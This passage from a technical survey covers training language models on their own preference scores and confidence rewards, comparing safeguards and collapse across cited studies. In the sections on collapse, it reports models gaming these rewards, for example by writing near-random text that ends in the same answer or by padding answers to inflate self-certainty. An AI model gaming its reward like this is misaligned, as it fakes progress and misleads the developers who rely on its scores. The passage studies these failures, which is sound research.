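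They also prove that the difference between the two responses' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their representations. This explains why the signal weakens as the responses become more similar, but because the constant depends on the pair, the proof doesn't by itself show that training must stop. In the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues, pairs with similar representations were also the most likely to lower the probability of both responses.

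The proposed remedy takes the two responses from different stages of training. The rejected response comes from the initial model whenever that model's worst sample scores lower than the current model's. To find better preferred responses, the developer trains a temporary next model, samples from it, and keeps its best response if the current model gives it a higher score. With about the same computation, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.7% to 29.4%. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 21.5% to 34.4%. The remedy keeps the training signal strong, but the model's own scores still determine which response is preferred, so a wider gap between them doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate.

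### What the safeguards add

**Replay** reuses preference pairs that an outside source labeled before the loop began. Chen, Liu and colleagues varied the share of these original pairs in DICE's training data from none to all.

| Model and benchmark | No replay | Best mixture | Original pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 13.4 |
| Zephyr, Arena-Hard | 17.6 | 18.4 | 13.0 |
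| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3, Arena-Hard | 39.1 | 39.1 | 24.5 |

The best mixture contained 50% original pairs for Zephyr and 10% for Llama 3. Replay helped Zephyr slightly and Llama 3 hardly at all, and the differences on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error. Chen, Liu and colleagues call replay critical, but these results don't support that, at least for two rounds. Performance also declined in the third round with replay. Replayed labels don't depend on the current model, but they describe old responses, so they can't reveal faults that have appeared since.

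The length penalty mattered far more. It adds an outside rule that preferred and rejected responses should have the same average length. Without it, preferred responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. In a Zephyr run without replay, removing the penalty lowered the first-round win rate from 18.9% to 13.3%, barely above the starting model. Doubling the penalty gave 14.4%, because the answers became too short.

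A fixed reference can limit how far the loop moves the model from its starting point. In one example, the reward is the latest log probability, $\beta = 2$ and the favored answer starts at 60%. If the developer resets the reference every round, the answer reaches 80% after three rounds and approaches 100%. If the reference remains the starting model, the answer reaches 68% after three rounds and levels off at about 69%. This limit exists only when $\beta$ is above 1. If the reward is the log ratio instead, an ideal loop with a fixed reference doesn't change the model, because the model already fits its own score perfectly.

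A fixed reference model does not protect the loop when the preferences are hard labels. The loop in the CREAM experiments degraded even though its scores were measured against the initial model. Even when a fixed reference works, it preserves the starting model's errors along with its strengths.

CREAM estimates how noisy the labels are by having the current and previous models rank the same responses. It averages Kendall's tau between the two rankings over all prompts and converts the result into a consistency rate $C = (\tau + 1)/2$. The loss then gives weight $C$ to each pair as labeled and $1 - C$ to the same pair with its labels reversed. If the models agree on eight of every ten comparisons, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. The loss is then lowest when the model predicts an 80% preference for the chosen response, so training has a finite target again. At $C = 0.5$, the two labelings have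 equal weight, so the target is no preference.

The single average makes training more cautious on every pair, including those on which the two models agree. It worked well for Llama 3, and Kendall's tau between successive models rose to 0.84. But the check can't detect a mistake that every version of the model makes, and even with it, the model ranked no more than about 70% of pairs correctly. Using an external reward model as the second ranker raised Llama 2's average accuracy after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but didn't help Llama 3.

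*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own score to filter outside labels. For each labeled pair, it subtracts the rejected response's log ratio from the preferred response's, and it drops pairs where this margin is small. It uses the same margin to select pairs from the model's new samples, and it combines scores from several rounds instead of relying on the latest model.

When the preference labels came from outside the model, training on the selected subset gave higher win rates than training on all the data, for four models from 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In a test with TinyLlama, the smallest of the four, selection also made the implicit reward less correlated with response length, while the reward remained closely correlated with GPT-4's scores. The filter probably helps because many low-margin pairs are ambiguous or mislabeled. However, a correctly labeled pair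 also has a low margin if its label contradicts the model, so the filter discards some of the corrections that outside labels could provide.

Fresh outside labels are the only safeguard here that adds new information about the responses the model writes now, but a few may not be enough to correct an error. Suppose the model's self-labels always favor a certain kind of wrong answer, and an outside judge rejects it 90% of the time. If the judge labels a tenth of the pairs and the model labels the rest, the wrong answer still wins 91% of comparisons. The judge would have to label about 56% of the pairs before the wrong answer lost most comparisons.

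A small set of fresh labels is more useful as a test. After each round, the developer can compare the model's ranking with the new labels and stop the loop or refit the score when agreement falls.

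## Reinforcement learning on the model's own confidence

Reinforcement learning can train on all the responses a model samples, while a preference loop uses only the best and worst. In 2025, several groups applied reinforcement learning to math and programming problems with the model's own confidence as the only reward. Confidence means how strongly the model's probabilities favor particular tokens or answers. Computing the reward for such problems normally requires correct answers or test programs, but a confidence reward needs neither.

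### Comparing answers within a group

The usual algorithm is GRPO, which, as described earlier, compares each sampled answer with the average of its group. If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation. The sign and size of the advantage set the direction and strength of the push on that answer's probability. With correct answers available, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table compares this with a confidence reward, the average log probability, for four answers to one problem.

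| Answer | Average log probability | Correct? | Advantage from correctness | Advantage from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.2 | No | -1 | +1.34 |
| B | -0.6 | Yes | +1 | +0.45 |
| C | -1.0 | Yes | +1 | -0.45 |
| D | -1.4 | No | -1 | -1.34 |

The confidence reward gives its strongest upward push to A, which is wrong, and pushes down C, which is right.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences. Scores of -0.50, -0.52, -0.54 and -0.56 would produce the same advantages as the scores in the table. When a correctness reward gives every answer in a group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the problem stops affecting the model. Confidence scores based on token probabilities almost never tie, so training can keep changing the model long after the useful differences have gone.

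### Four confidence scores

The first score is the average log probability, the same likelihood score that SimPO uses, although papers on this subject often call it "trajectory-level entropy". To define the next two, let $p_t(v)$ be the model's probability for token $v$ at position $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$\text{negative token entropy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

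$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \log\big(V\, p_t(v)\big).$$

At each position, negative token entropy uses the average log probability of all possible tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of the log probability of the chosen token. Rewarding negative entropy has the opposite effect to the entropy bonus discussed earlier. Self-certainty is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's distribution. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how small the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

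A vocabulary of four tokens shows the differences.

| Next-token probabilities | Token chosen | Log probability | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | First | -0.36 | -0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | First | -0.36 | -0.70 | 1.32 |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | Second | -1.27 | -0.70 | 1.32 |

At each position, only the log probability depends on which token the answer contains there. The chosen token affects entropy and self-certainty only at later positions, so neither is a likelihood.

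The fourth score is agreement, for which software extracts the final answer from each response in the group and gives a reward of 1 to the responses that match the most common answer. The likelihood of a final answer is the sum of the likelihoods of all the responses that end in it, and the most common answer in the group is an estimate of the one with the highest total. Agreement is therefore closely related to likelihood, but it does not depend on wording. It works only where software can tell whether two answers are the same.

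### The early gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the reward in GRPO and called the method Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with seven answers per problem. The table gives percent accuracy on two math and two programming benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
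|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Agreement | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty came within four points of rewarding correct answers on math and did better on programming, even though the training problems contained no code. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the reward covers the whole response, which encourages the model to explain its reasoning before it answers. After ten updates, the model had already reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly above its final results.

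In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered token entropy in three ways. They fine-tuned a model on its own unlabeled outputs, used negative entropy as a reinforcement learning reward, and adjusted the token scores during generation without changing any weights. They report substantial improvements in math, physics and coding. With the last method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Because its weights didn't change, the model must already have had the ability.

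*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that ten updates on a single unlabeled problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from better use of what the model had already learned.

### Why concentrating probability can raise accuracy

The proposed explanation is sharpening, in which training shifts probability toward the model's most likely answer. This raises accuracy if that answer is usually right. Suppose that on 70% of problems a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On the other 30%, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 51%. If training puts all the probability on the most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 70%. If the proportions of the two kinds of problem are reversed, the same training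 lowers accuracy from 39% to 30%.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that training on agreement makes the model converge on the majority answer if that answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. An ideal update with KL penalty $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong. The different lines of reasoning that lead to the answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model can still vary its reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result and calls this convergence reward hacking when the most likely answer is wrong.

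He et al. also trained a small Qwen 3 model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with average log probability as the reward. They checked the model's answer when it chose the most probable token at each step. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct from early on, although choosing the most probable token at each step had initially given a wrong answer.

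### When accuracy turns down

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed training for longer. Its setup was close to Intuitor's, with the same training problems, KL penalty and number of problems per update (128). The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500 with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
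| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Only the model that already had extensive math training kept improving. The others peaked by update 20 or declined from the start. Training with other scores as the reward could fail even sooner. Qwen2.5-3B broke down and its answers suddenly became much shorter within 20 updates when the reward was average log probability, and within 40 when it was token entropy.

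Zhang and colleagues connect the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often mark a point where the model reconsiders. The model produces these words at high-entropy positions, so rewarding low entropy makes them less common. In Qwen3-1.7B's answers, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates. At first this stopped the model from repeatedly checking a correct answer, but later it made the model settle on its first idea even when it was wrong.

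Rewarding agreement among the model's responses works for longer but also fails. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 harder competition problems. Average accuracy on three held-out competition sets roughly doubled, reaching about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually achieved. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all the responses agree.

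The numbers of updates in these studies aren't directly comparable because the studies used different numbers of problems per update. Zhang and colleagues used 2,560 problems in 20 updates, while Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per update, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems in 400 to 600 updates.

The most thorough search for stable settings was by He and colleagues, who tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem for five rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable choices, training with agreement as the reward collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

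The five rewards failed in different ways. Response likelihood led to very short answers, while average log probability and token entropy led to repetition. These are the length effects described earlier for ranking losses, but here no outside label limits them. Self-certainty and agreement failed more slowly.

Zhao and colleagues suggested that self-certainty resists this kind of exploitation if the latest model is always used to compute it. When they scored responses with a frozen copy of the starting model instead, the trained model had learned by about update 100 to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer. Scoring with the latest model prevented this in their run, but it doesn't always work, since Zhang and colleagues also used the latest model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that self-certainty training collapsed after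 about 200 updates even on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the only model it tested that stayed stable when agreement was the reward.

The kind of collapse also affects how much of its other ability the model keeps. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model whose math training had collapsed under an agreement reward did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. It had learned to put the same wrong answer in the final-answer box, but its reasoning stayed largely intact. Self-certainty and entropy rewards concentrated probability on a very small set of tokens, which affects everything the model writes.

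### How much of the gain is better reasoning?

Some of the early gain comes from formatting. Math benchmarks usually count a correct final answer as wrong unless it is inside a box. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 answers by correctness and format during training.

| Answers | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Correct, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
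| All correct answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The paper gives 235 as the last total, but its categories add up to 261, which also matches its accuracy figures. With either number, the model solved no more problems after 20 updates than before, and only the presentation of its answers improved. It then began to solve fewer problems.

Length limits can also create gains. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per answer on MATH500, and Qwen3-1.7B sometimes reached the right result but hit the limit while still checking it. Training that shortens answers therefore raises the score even if reasoning doesn't improve. With token entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH500 after 60 updates. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, it fell from 50.0% to 38.5%. AIME has few problems, so its result is noisy, but the contrast suggests that the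 limit explains much of the MATH500 gain.

A weak starting score also makes the improvement look larger. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the starting model mostly wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which uses an entropy reward, attributes its largest gains to math models that began near zero because they didn't follow instructions. It also reports gains on models that already followed instructions well, whereas Zhang and colleagues' instruction-tuned model only got worse. One possible reason for the difference is that the entropy-reward models were trained on the test questions, without the answers, and collapse is less common in that setting.

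Controls with uninformative rewards can show how much of a gain depends on the reward. If the reward is random, the advantage is unrelated to the answer, so the updates cancel on average, like the push against random samples in the linear version of SPIN. Any consistent gain must come from something else, such as the algorithm's limits on large updates. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models improved with spurious rewards, or appeared to improve because they had seen the test problems before. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

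Zhao and colleagues ran their own random-reward control, which collapsed, while rewarding self-certainty gave steady improvement in the same setup. This is good evidence that self-certainty carried some useful information there. They also report gains on Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen models.

He and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority. After 100 updates, the majority answers were all still wrong, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had risen. They think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, which may explain why it did no harm but doesn't explain the improvement. The model can't have learned correct solutions from wrong answers, so better formatting or more decisive answers seem more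 likely causes.

Better formatting probably doesn't explain all of the gains from training on self-certainty. Self-certainty improved Qwen2.5-3B's score on LiveCodeBench, but training with correct answers didn't, even though it gave the model the same chance to learn a tidy format. A convincing test would start from a model that already formats its answers well, allow it enough tokens to finish, and compare the confidence reward with a random one across several model families. Without those controls, a rise in benchmark accuracy is weak evidence of better reasoning.

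### What predicts collapse

Zhang and colleagues found that models with high initial entropy improved most. To test this within one model family, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.44 or below improved little or not at all.

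When He and colleagues trained models on agreement, they found almost the opposite. SFT models started with lower entropy than their base models but lasted longer. Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 updates, while its SFT version improved before it collapsed. The two results are compatible if entropy predicts how much a model can gain from writing more decisively and the quality of its most likely answers determines how long the gain lasts.

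He and colleagues therefore propose measuring the collapse. Their Model Collapse Step is the update at which the accuracy of the agreement reward falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with correct answers. Finding the collapse step used about a fifth as many tokens as that training. However, the seven collapse steps fall into two groups, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195, so the correlation may mainly reflect a difference between two kinds of model. He and colleagues also say the measure needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with correct rewards, so measuring the collapse requires labels even though the training doesn't.

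### Rewarding the likelihood of a known answer

A model's likelihood can also score its reasoning when the answer is already known. The model writes a line of reasoning $c$ for a prompt $x$, and the reward is the likelihood it then gives the known answer $a^*$, $\pi(a^* \mid x, c)$. The choice of $a^*$ adds information from outside the model.

Suppose the correct answer is 12. After one line of reasoning, the model gives 15 a probability of 0.90 and 12 a probability of 0.05. After another, it gives 12 a probability of 0.60. A reward for confidence in the final answer is higher for the first line (0.90 versus 0.60), but a reward for the probability of the known correct answer is higher for the second (0.60 versus 0.05).

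On average over the model's own reasoning, this reward is

$$\sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, \pi(a^* \mid x, c) = \pi(a^* \mid x),$$

which is the probability that the model ends with exactly the known answer. A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise has the same average. The likelihood gives a more detailed signal, though. If every sampled answer is wrong, the match reward is zero for all of them and training learns nothing, but the correct answer may still have a likelihood of 0.01 after one line of reasoning and 0.001 after another.

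Using the log-likelihood as the reward, instead of the plain likelihood, connects it to SFT. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)$ can't exceed $\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$, the negative of the SFT loss on the answer. Maximizing the average therefore raises a lower bound on the SFT objective, while leaving the model free to choose its reasoning. The log reward also penalizes reasoning far more heavily than the plain likelihood does when that reasoning makes the correct answer very unlikely.

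This kind of reward doesn't need a program to check the answer, so developers could use it for questions with written reference answers. But it scores one exact wording, so reasoning that leads to the same conclusion in different words can earn too little. The reward can also be based on ordinary text instead of a reference answer. In a method called RLP, a model reasons before predicting the next token and is rewarded for how much the reasoning raises the log probability of the actual next token. If that token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain in log probability is 0.92. The text supplies information from outside the model, including any mistakes its writers made.

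### Stopping rules and outside checks

Early stopping is the simplest protection. Shafayat and colleagues used correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, to choose when to stop training. Accuracy on other test sets was close to its peak at that point, because it peaked at nearly the same time on all of them. A small set of outside labels can preserve most of the gain but can't increase it.

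They also tried computing the majority answers once, with the starting model, and training on those fixed labels. This was much more stable than voting again with each new model and worked about as well. In the Intuitor experiment, by contrast, a frozen scorer was easier to exploit. A frozen scorer rates any text the model writes, so the model can search for text that scores well. A fixed answer to each problem leaves much less to exploit, and giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns the maximum reward.

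Choosing easier problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the model's initial answers agreed most, the model kept improving for three passes through the data and performed about as well as one trained with correct answers on the full set. Selecting by agreement needs no labels and makes the majority answer more likely to be right.

Training is also less likely to collapse on a small dataset. He and colleagues trained for 600 updates on between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model quickly settles on one answer to each problem in a small set, after which agreement no longer provides a training signal. A large set keeps supplying new problems, and giving them all the same answer is an easy way to raise the reward. This is a reason to do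 confidence training on a small group of test questions just before answering them. Shafayat and colleagues tried this, but the gain over taking a majority vote from the starting model was limited.

He and colleagues recommend replacing confidence with verification where checking an answer is easier than finding it. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The same model wrote a solution and then judged in a separate step whether it was correct. This worked much better than rewarding average log probability. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The method worked on this model with both checking prompts they tried, but on the base model with only one.

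He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the model was still the judge. The base model's judgements became less accurate around update 200, as training began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered. A short program can check a Countdown solution exactly, and training can't change the result.
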